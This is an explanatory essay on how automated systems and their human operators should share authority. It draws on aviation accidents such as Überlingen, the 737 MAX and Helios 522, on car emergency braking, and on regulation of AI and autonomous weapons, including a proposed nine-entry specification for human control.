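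The problem Auto GCAS solves is unusually simple because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Another aircraft is harder to avoid because it moves and may manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a system that also prevents mid-air collisions, but the project still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange positions when the laboratory described it. Identifying a hostile aircraft is harder still, because the pilot may never learn whether the machine was right.

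### Automatic recovery in small aircraft

LeClair and colleagues want to bring automatic ground avoidance to small private aircraft. Their company, Blackbird Aerospace, tested an experimental version for 61.3 hours over 53 flights. The system avoided the ground when pilots recreated past accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

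A civil autopilot usually pulls less than 2 g, so it would seem to need to start recoveries early, which makes them annoying. In the tests, giving the computer several escape routes reduced this problem, since a turn may avoid a ridge that a gentle climb would not clear. Designers must also decide whether the autopilot should then keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, hand the aircraft back at once, or return to what it was doing before.

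An automatic recovery can also cause a crash, for example if an error in the map makes the aircraft climb into another hazard. LeClair and colleagues use a measure from airliner collision avoidance, which can be written as

risk ratio = (U + I) / C,

where *C* is the number of collisions expected without the system, *U* is the number it fails to prevent and *I* is the number it causes. If a system left 20 of 100 expected collisions unprevented and caused five new ones, its risk ratio would be 0.25. Any ratio below 1 means fewer collisions overall. LeClair and colleagues nevertheless think that regulators should treat collisions the system causes more strictly than those it fails to prevent, because in the first case the aircraft was safe until the machine acted.

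### When a pilot does not respond

An emergency landing system takes over for much longer. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It broadcasts its plans by radio, and air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way.

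In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver, in what Garmin called the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency. The system engaged automatically after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and their company said they chose to leave the system in control. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real landing, but weaker evidence that it can detect when a pilot needs it, because it responded to the loss of cabin pressure while both pilots could still fly.

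In extended minimum-crew operations, an idea Airbus and Dassault have supported, one pilot would fly an airliner during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency finished a research project on the idea in 2025 and concluded that the evidence could not sufficiently show it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers' concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

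Automation that can hold a course for hours does not enable a resting pilot to take over quickly in an emergency. The captain of Air France 447 did not identify the stall when he returned from his rest, although two other pilots were already at the controls. With only one pilot on duty, automation would have to keep the aircraft safe until the other had woken up, reached the cockpit and understood the situation. Pilots' unions oppose this arrangement and argue that a second pilot catches errors, which is a safety argument independent of their interest in protecting jobs.

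### Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fighter pilot gives the uncrewed jet a task, and its software flies it. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, over Nevada. General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and L3Harris ran the demonstration, which showed that the commands and the data link worked. It did not measure how well a pilot could direct the drone while fighting.

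A pilot flying a fighter has little time to give a drone detailed orders. One solution is to prepare "plays", which are patterns of coordinated activity that a person can call up with one command, as in team sports. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends preparing such routines and rehearsing them in realistic scenarios. Much of the decision can then be made before the flight, when there is time to think. If none of the plays fits the situation, the pilot must either improvise or let the drone carry on.

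### Measuring workload and reading brain signals

A machine could also adjust its help to how busy a person is. Engineers at Oregon State University use wearable sensors to record a pilot's heart activity, sweating, brain waves, blinking and pupil size in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. Software estimates the pilot's workload within seconds, and an augmented-reality display can then simplify a checklist or point to an instrument. The university's *Research tackles human-AI teaming for critical decision-making* describes this method but gives no results.

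Some older evidence suggests that giving people extra help when their workload is high can work. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) gave drone operators in a laboratory extra help when physiological measurements indicated a high workload. The operators did better than they did with no help or with help at random times, so the timing mattered. Neerincx and colleagues also cite a 2010 study that found efficiency gains from adaptive automation in a real command-and-control setting. Their own paper draws on earlier research and two expert workshops, and reports no new experiment. They note that monitoring workload may conflict with people's privacy.

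An estimate of a pilot's workload that takes several seconds is too slow for a decision the pilot must make in two or three. It is more realistic to use the estimate to spot an overloaded pilot early and remove some tasks before an emergency. Even removing tasks early could backfire if the display changes just when the pilot needs something familiar.

A system that reads a driver's brain and muscle signals could detect an intention to brake before the pedal moves. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, Haufe, Treder and colleagues (2011) recorded these signals from 18 people in a driving simulator. They calculated that such a system could detect the intention 0.13 seconds earlier than one that waited for the pedal to move. A car at 100 km/h travels about 3.6 metres in that time, so braking that much earlier could make a crash less severe.

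A braking system that reads brain signals would require drivers to wear electrodes, and it would have to avoid braking hard when it misread a signal. Automatic emergency braking needs neither electrodes nor a driver who has noticed the danger. The brain signal appears only once the driver has begun to react, so it would have been little help to the test-track drivers who looked straight at an obstacle but expected the car to stop.

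## Who should prevail when human and machine disagree?

A driver can usually override automatic emergency braking by flooring the accelerator, but an F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance can override the pilot's stick movements. In both cases, the designers decided in advance how to settle a disagreement. Good arguments exist for favouring either side, but each holds only under certain conditions.

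### Reasons to give priority to the person or the machine

People often know things that no sensor measures. A military pilot closing on another aircraft may know that it is a tanker waiting to refuel them, while software that tracks only positions would register a collision course. This is a reason for the person to prevail only if they have information that the machine lacks and have had time to take it in. People can also improvise when something happens that the designers did not foresee, but first they have to recognise what is happening, which the crew of Air France 447 never did.

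Another argument concerns accountability. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) proposes a design principle called "defer to people". It argues that people are always responsible for what an automated system does, even while the automation is in control, so they must be able to take full control of it. It adds that the automation should not influence their judgement so strongly that they fail to take control. The principle is one of 14 that Jalaeian and colleagues drew from 120 articles and revised after feedback from practitioners, but they have not tested whether the principles make systems safer.

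The accountability argument is mainly about fairness, since nobody should be held responsible for something they could not prevent. It is not evidence that the person will choose better than the machine. A regulator could also address the fairness concern by holding the manufacturer responsible for what the machine does.

The first argument for the machine is speed, which matters when a decision is needed faster than a person can respond and much less when there is a minute to spare. Computers are also precise, as long as their measurements are correct. Software is not affected by panic, but it also won't flag readings that make no sense unless someone has programmed it to check them.

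### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest. If one is on course to pass too close, TCAS first warns the pilots and then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

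The timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down just as its TCAS calls for a climb and the Boeing's TCAS calls for a descent |
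| 33 | A third Tupolev pilot points out the call to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls for a faster climb |
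| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

The Tupolev crew had a reasonable case for following the controller. He was responsible for separating the aircraft, his instruction came first, and he repeated it. But he did not know about either advisory, because TCAS did not send them to the ground. FlightGlobal also notes that a controller's radar is less accurate and slower to update than the aircraft's own system. The Tupolev's commander had spotted the Boeing, but BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight in the dark, at a closing speed of more than 700 knots.

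### Why one crew's choice can defeat both

The TCAS computers on two aircraft exchange data so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, so its crew got the instruction to descend so that the two flight paths would not cross.

The standard advisory calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If the aircraft start at the same height and change speed instantly, the height between them after *t* minutes is

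s = |v₁ − v₂| × t,

where *v₁* and *v₂* are their vertical speeds, with descent counted as negative. Here is the result after half a minute.

| Crew told to climb | Crew told to descend | Height between them |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 750 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet |

A crew that ignores its advisory therefore halves the protection, and one that does the opposite removes it. The Boeing's crew followed its system's advisories and was no safer for it. When they obeyed the advisory to descend faster, the vertical distance between the aircraft shrank.

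The software could reverse its advice only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least four seconds remained, and the aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended, so the software did not reverse its advice. A later version of TCAS can do so in this situation.

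### How the rules on priority changed

Before the collision, pilots had contradictory instructions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that nothing in its procedures should stop pilots "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. But under a 1997 training guideline, which ICAO (2002) reprinted, pilots were to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but also described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions. According to FlightGlobal, both crews followed their own countries' procedures, and ICAO's wording allowed both.

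The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis for deciding than TCAS can provide. In October 2002 it asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories. The ICAO Council approved new procedures for 2003.

Under ICAO's amended text, pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. Even then, they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, the one response that can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also requires pilots to follow the advisory.

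EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a conflict in which two crews followed TCAS advisories that contradicted their controller. They passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. One good outcome can't show how often the rule helps, but these crews, unlike those at Überlingen, could rely on each other. The technology is also improving. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, simulations suggest that a successor to TCAS would make near-collisions about 20% less likely, with fewer reversals and unnecessary alerts.

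### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Tupolev crew overruled a system that was right, but the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners struggled against one that was wrong. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor was faulty. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that MCAS relied on this sensor alone and that pilots had not been told the system existed.

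The same aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, but their defect report was incomplete. On the next flight, the captain used switches on his control wheel to raise the nose more than 20 times. Each time MCAS stopped, then started again a few seconds later. This crew did not switch off the motor and eventually lost control.

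Jalaeian and colleagues use the 737 MAX to show what happens when automation does not defer to people. But the pilots had a way to take control, which the previous crew had used. The Lion Air crew had to work out that they needed it while dealing with several other alarms and without knowing that MCAS existed.

The Ethiopian crew had more information. According to the NTSB, Boeing had told all operators of the aircraft about MCAS four months before the crash. The crew switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail enough by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

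Investigators disagreed about whether the crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, blamed the repeated nose-down commands and called the activation "unrecoverable". The NTSB replied that the crew could have regained control by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. French investigators also said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to what happened in the cockpit.

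Even if the NTSB is right that recovery was possible, the override was not necessarily adequate. In 2019, the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots who can follow a procedure when they are prepared for a single problem may not manage it when several surprise them close to the ground.

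Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is weak enough that pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The first change makes MCAS less likely to act on bad data, and the other two make its mistakes easier to correct.

A similar struggle had already occurred on an Airbus A300 in 1994. The pilots of a China Airlines flight tried to land at Nagoya while the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning the landing. They pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The autopilot was later modified so that pilots could override it by hand.

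### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

MCAS moved the aircraft without a pilot's command. Other flight software only limits what pilots can do, and designers can make these limits hard or soft. The Airbus A320 has hard limits in normal operation, so the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than about 2.5 g or stalling, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, which has soft limits, the control wheel resists beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

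A hard limit lets pilots react quickly. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft at the edge of what it can safely do. With a soft limit, the pilot has to find that edge by feel, and a frightened pilot may pull too little or too much.

Soft limits, which a pilot can override, are useful when exceeding the limit is less dangerous than obeying it. Airliners must be built to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, so one designed for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g, possibly with damage. Levelling out from a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second takes about 1,140 metres of height at 2.5 g but only about 650 metres at 3.75 g, if the wings can produce that much lift. A pilot who began levelling out 900 metres above the ground would therefore crash at 2.5 g but could avoid the ground at 3.75 g. In 1985, a China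 Airlines Boeing 747 pulled about 5 g while recovering from a dive over the Pacific, and landed with a damaged tail and everyone alive. A hard limit on g might have prevented that recovery, though limits on bank angle might also have prevented the dive.

Hard limits also depend on good data. When the speed readings failed on Air France 447, the computers dropped the protection against stalling, so a crew used to a hard limit suddenly had to fly without it. In 2008, the computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 acted on false readings and abruptly pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. A hard limit therefore makes most sense when several independent sensors supply the data and exceeding the limit would almost never help. A soft limit is better when exceeding it may save the aircraft and the pilot has time to decide.

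### Overriding emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is closer to a soft limit. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers these systems in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. The action is supposed to show that the driver is aware of the emergency.

There are good reasons to let a driver override automatic braking. The driver may already be steering around the obstacle, or may realise that the car has mistaken a harmless object for one. The driver may also know that a lorry is close behind. Unnecessary braking on an empty road delays the driver by a few seconds, but with a lorry behind, it could cause a crash.

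The override mostly helps drivers who are already responding. A driver who is looking elsewhere when the brakes come on has little chance to judge whether braking is right. A driver's intent is also hard to infer from the pedals, since someone who floors the accelerator may want to escape or may have meant to press the brake. Designers can require a firm, sustained press before the car cancels the braking, but this also delays drivers who accelerate on purpose.

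### What should decide who prevails

A machine's overall accuracy matters less than how often it is right when the person disagrees. Suppose there are two possible actions, one of them correct. The machine chooses correctly 99% of the time and the person 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 5.9% of cases, and the machine is right in 84% of those. The person should prevail only if

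pₕ(1 − pₘ) × Lₘ > pₘ(1 − pₕ) × Lₕ,

where *pₕ* and *pₘ* are the chances that the human and the machine are right, *Lₘ* is the loss from following the machine when it is wrong, and *Lₕ* is the loss from following the person when they are wrong. With these invented numbers, the machine's errors would have to be more than five times as costly as the person's to justify giving the person priority.

But the probabilities have to describe the moment of disagreement. Once its sensor had failed, MCAS was wrong every time it acted, however well it worked on other flights. Designers can address this by having the machine compare independent sensors and yield to the person when the readings conflict. The problem is harder when the machine cannot detect that its data are wrong, because then only the person can.

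A machine can reasonably act first if the person can undo its action before it does much harm. A single nose-down push from MCAS was fairly easy to correct, but the original software kept repeating it, and each correction took attention the pilots needed to find the cause. Near the ground, even one wrong push may leave too little height to recover.

The losses also include harm to anyone who relies on the action. The software's advisory to the Tupolev was half of a joint manoeuvre, and the Boeing's crew was already flying the other half. A Tupolev pilot who thought only about his own aircraft might have weighed the advisory against the controller's judgement and followed the controller. When people have to coordinate without talking, a fixed rule can be safer than individual judgement, even if that judgement is usually good. They have to learn the rule beforehand, which is one reason to put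 priority in writing.

The power to override a machine is also of little use to people who don't know that it is acting. The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose going down, but they had no explanation that would have led them to the right switches. A machine that can act against a person's commands should therefore show that it is acting, for what purpose and how to stop it.

Deferring to people is a sensible default when the person is alert, knows what the machine is doing and has time to respond. Jalaeian and colleagues go further, saying that systems must always allow a human override. But designers still have to choose what counts as an override. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance can ignore the stick during a recovery, since a disoriented or unconscious pilot may be pushing it the wrong way, but the pilot can still cancel the recovery with a separate switch. Pressing a dedicated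 switch usually reflects a decision, which is not always true of moving the controls. Deferring to people also offers little help when they disagree with each other. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew deferred to the controller, while the Boeing crew relied on the Tupolev crew to follow the machine.

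## What would clear parameters on human authority specify?

A written rule about who prevails must also specify when and how a person can use that authority. The usual promise that "a human makes the final decision" leaves this out. Suppose an airliner loses cabin pressure and its computer is ready to descend to breathable air. In one design, the computer waits for a pilot to press a button. In another, it starts down after 15 seconds unless the pilots cancel. A manufacturer could truthfully say of both designs that the pilots make the final decision, and the two behave much alike while the pilots are awake. But if both pilots pass out, only the second aircraft descends.

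The promise also doesn't specify how long the pilots have to cancel or what they must know. With only two seconds, they would be in charge in name only. If the only evidence of a pressure loss comes from the sensor that triggered the computer, a pilot's agreement with the computer adds nothing to the sensor's reading.

### Nine entries

The specification below combines the NATO working group's conditions for meaningful control, Baum and Laux's distinction between approving and vetoing, and lessons from the Tempe and Überlingen accidents and the 737 MAX. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

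1. The decision covered, including where it starts and ends. A car may need approval to change lanes and none to brake.
2. Who may authorise, veto or abort the action, and who prevails if those people disagree.
3. The default if nobody answers.
4. The minimum review time, counted from when the person has the relevant information.
5. Information that the person can check without relying on the machine.
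6. The operating envelope, and what the system does at its edge.
7. The handover procedure, including how each side knows that control has passed.
8. The maximum number of systems or decisions that one person may handle at once.
9. What the system logs, who reads the log, and what they can change as a result.

The table gives illustrative values for these parameters in two cases. In the first, a driver is reading while a level 3 car travels at 130 km/h towards motorway roadworks it can't handle. In the second, an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet. An engineer would have to justify each value for a real system.

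| Entry | Car approaching roadworks | Airliner losing cabin pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Whether the driver resumes control before the roadworks. Emergency braking is separate | Whether to descend to 10,000 feet, or to the lowest safe height over mountains. Where to land is separate |
| Authority | The driver may take control at any time. The car may withhold it from a driver who isn't watching the road | Either pilot may start the descent at once. Cancelling it takes both |
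| Default on silence | The car stops before the roadworks, on the hard shoulder if it can | The aircraft descends |
| Minimum review time | 15 seconds before the car starts to slow | 15 seconds before the descent starts |
| Independent information | A direct view of the road and mirrors | A second pressure sensor with its own display and power supply |
| Operating envelope | Motorways, up to 130 km/h, with at least 870 metres' notice of roadworks | Above 25,000 feet, with a working autopilot and terrain map. Traffic and terrain warnings take precedence |
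| Handover | Sound and vibration, then hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, then a distinct tone when control passes | A spoken countdown. After levelling off, the computer flies until a pilot presses a dedicated switch |
| Maximum load | One car, one request at a time | One aircraft, with less urgent alerts held back during the countdown |
| Logging and review | Times of the request, glances, inputs and transfer. Engineers study the slowest responses every month | Both sensor readings, the countdown and every button press. The airline reviews each activation and cancellation |

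The entries constrain one another. If the car travels at speed *v*, gives the driver a review time *t* and then brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop before the roadworks. At 130 km/h, with 15 seconds of review and gentle braking at 2 m/s², that comes to about 870 metres. A car that learns of the roadworks only when its camera sees them 250 metres ahead could keep the same promise only at 49 km/h or less. The designer then has to supply better maps, lower the speed limit, brake harder or give the driver less time. A specification that listed the speed and the review time without the detection distance would hide this conflict.

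In the cockpit, the review time has an upper limit as well as a lower one. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can usually act sensibly for only 30 to 60 seconds, and a sudden loss of pressure shortens that further. Pilots without their masks would be unable to use much of a one-minute veto window, even though it might seem to show more respect for their authority. Lack of oxygen also makes people confused and sometimes overconfident, so cancelling the descent takes both pilots, while one is enough to start it.

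### What silence should mean

In the cockpit case, each pilot is a switch, because the plane descends unless one of them cancels the descent within 15 seconds. If the default were "stay at altitude" and the other eight entries were unchanged, the pilots would be a gate, because the plane would descend only if they approved it within those 15 seconds.

In August 2005, Helios Airways flight 522 climbed away from Cyprus without its cabin pressurising. The crew misunderstood the warning and lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the programmed route to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. The autopilot worked as designed, but its designers had not specified what it should do if the crew stopped responding.

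The same change has a different effect in the car. With the default in the table, the driver is a gate for continuing the journey, since the car stops unless the driver takes over. If the car instead slowed down and drove on through the roadworks unless the driver objected, the driver would be a switch. A third default is to hand over control when the 15 seconds run out, whether or not the driver has responded. This nominally gives the human the most authority, but it would leave nobody driving if the driver had not responded.

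A missing answer can also be evidence. Suppose that 1 in 20 cabin-pressure alarms is genuine, and that crews fail to answer 40% of genuine alarms, because they are losing consciousness, but only 2% of false ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 are genuine and 20 of those go unanswered. The other 950 are false and 19 of those go unanswered. An alarm that nobody answers is therefore genuine about half the time, compared with 5% of alarms overall. The machine should act on silence if

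p × Lₘ > (1 − p) × L_f,

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is genuine given that nobody has answered, *Lₘ* is the loss from failing to act on a genuine alarm and *L_f* is the loss from acting on a false one. The numbers are invented, but an unnecessary descent costs fuel and time while a missed one may kill everyone, so the case for descending is strong.

An operator's silence is less informative in other settings. If the operator of an armed drone stops answering, the most likely cause may be a jammed radio link, which is not evidence of who is in the vehicle the drone is following. By default, the drone should usually hold fire. The difficult exception is an interceptor facing an incoming missile.

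### What the current rules specify

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Most of these requirements describe abilities but don't specify when or how fast a person must be able to use them. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule specifies the decision, the number of people who must approve it, and the default if they don't, which is to take no action.

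The duties in Article 14 were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern the car or the airliner, because the detail for road vehicles and civil aviation is left to separate laws, whose future rules must take the Act's requirements into account. The Act excludes military systems.

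The US Department of Defense's weapons directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the 2012 version's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in an annotated copy. Under the definitions quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, though the operator can override it. The directive calls for "appropriate" judgment from both operators, although only the first must act before the weapon can engage.

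Lawfare explains that the directive bans no type of weapon, although many people assume it forbids the second kind. It only specifies which weapons need an extra review before development. Senior officials can waive that review for urgent military need, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic thought in 2023 that no weapon had yet gone through the review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, so the 2023 text is apparently still the latest public version. The memorandum defines "controllability" as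 being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct it as needed. This definition requires a means of intervening but sets no time limit, so a person who corrects the software after a strike might satisfy it.

US targeting doctrine may be moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026. The revision says that humans currently initiate actions, but it also refers to future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements can both be true, because the first is about future systems and the official did not say which decisions are critical.

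The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in civil aviation in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The guidance sorts systems by how much they assist, work with or replace the person. A company seeking approval has to describe each task and the conditions of use. It also has to propose when the system's explanations will reach the user, given the urgency of the situation, and the agency judges that timing.

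The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits in an automated car, in a position to drive, while an approved system does the driving. A user-in-charge is not criminally liable for the way the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again after taking over or ignoring a takeover request for too long. The Act requires that the request leave the person enough time to respond and that the car cope safely if they don't. The detailed rules come later, and the government has said it aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

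| Entry | EU AI Act | US Directive 3000.09 | European aviation guidance | UK user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | High-risk uses, mostly not single decisions | Use of force by weapons with some autonomy | Each task the company describes | Driving while the approved system is on |
| Authority | Overseers can override or stop. Two people confirm a biometric match | Commanders and operators, in roles that vary by weapon | The user, to a degree that depends on the type of system | The user may take over |
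| Default on silence | Undefined, except for biometric matches | Stop or ask the operator if the weapon can't keep within its limits. Otherwise undefined | Left to the company's design | The car must cope safely |
| Minimum review time | Undefined | Undefined | No general figure | "Enough" time, with no figure in the Act |
| Independent information | Undefined, apart from separate checks of biometric matches | An understandable interface, but no second source | Explanations from the system, with no general rule on a second source | Undefined |
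| Operating envelope | The purpose and limits that the provider states | Limits of time, area and other conditions for each weapon | The company defines it | The places and circumstances named in the approval |
| Handover | A stop to a safe state | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Left to the company's design | A takeover request, then a change in legal responsibility |
| Maximum load | Undefined | Undefined | Workload to be considered, with no general limit | One car, since the user must be in it |
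| Logging and review | Automatic logs, which users normally keep for at least six months | Review before fielding, with no set record of each decision | Recording for safety monitoring | Companies share data, and inspectors can investigate incidents |

None of the four gives a minimum review time in seconds, although UN Regulation 157 does for automated lane-keeping. A text with a narrower subject can be more specific. A car on a road can usually stop fairly safely, so a law about cars can require that as a fallback. The AI Act covers uses ranging from exam marking to power grids, and no single default would suit them all.

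That explains why Article 14 sets no time in seconds better than why it requires no second source of information. Under Article 14, overseers should know about automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't give them anything to check the machine against. Even the rule on biometric matches only partly solves this, because two people who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name could easily make the same mistake.

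### The UN conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A draft text for the 2026 talks would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, US and Russian diplomats had that requirement deleted in September, along with requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably and that ethical considerations play a part in their use. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations, and neither government gave it a comment.

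The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.

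Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said countries had missed an opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

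On human control, the conference agreed on a process and a deadline. It did not decide whether a person must approve a strike, what a weapon should do when nobody responds, or how much time a person must have to review a target. Existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, but they don't settle those questions either.

### The case for "appropriate" judgement

In the UN talks, the US government has defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. This is a serious argument, because fifteen seconds of review might be far too little for a strike on a building, while the same delay might kill the crew of a ship under missile attack. Required review times can also go out of date as machines and training improve, and if the law sets a minimum, everyone may provide only that minimum. An enemy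 who knew how long a human had to veto a machine's decision could plan an attack around it.

A flexible standard can come with a demanding process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive made the review of autonomous weapons clearer, so project managers would know which criteria they had to satisfy. He thought its purpose was to let them go ahead.

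Nobody can test whether a system meets a standard that doesn't say what counts as meeting it. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves key terms ambiguous, and Harvard's clinic made the same complaint about "appropriate". Even people whose jobs depend on the policy can misunderstand it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who worked on requirements for countering drones. He said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement, which CSIS says was "simply wrong".

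Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, said it sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle whether a soldier should be in the loop or on it (C4ISRNET, *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

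Both arguments are compatible with a law that fixes the questions and leaves the answers open. The law could keep the word "appropriate" and still require a named official to sign written answers to all nine questions for each system before anyone uses it. The answers for a ship's defences might set a review time of zero and a strict operating envelope, while those for a planned strike might set ten minutes and a default of holding fire. The military could keep the answers secret from the enemy and still show them to an inspector.

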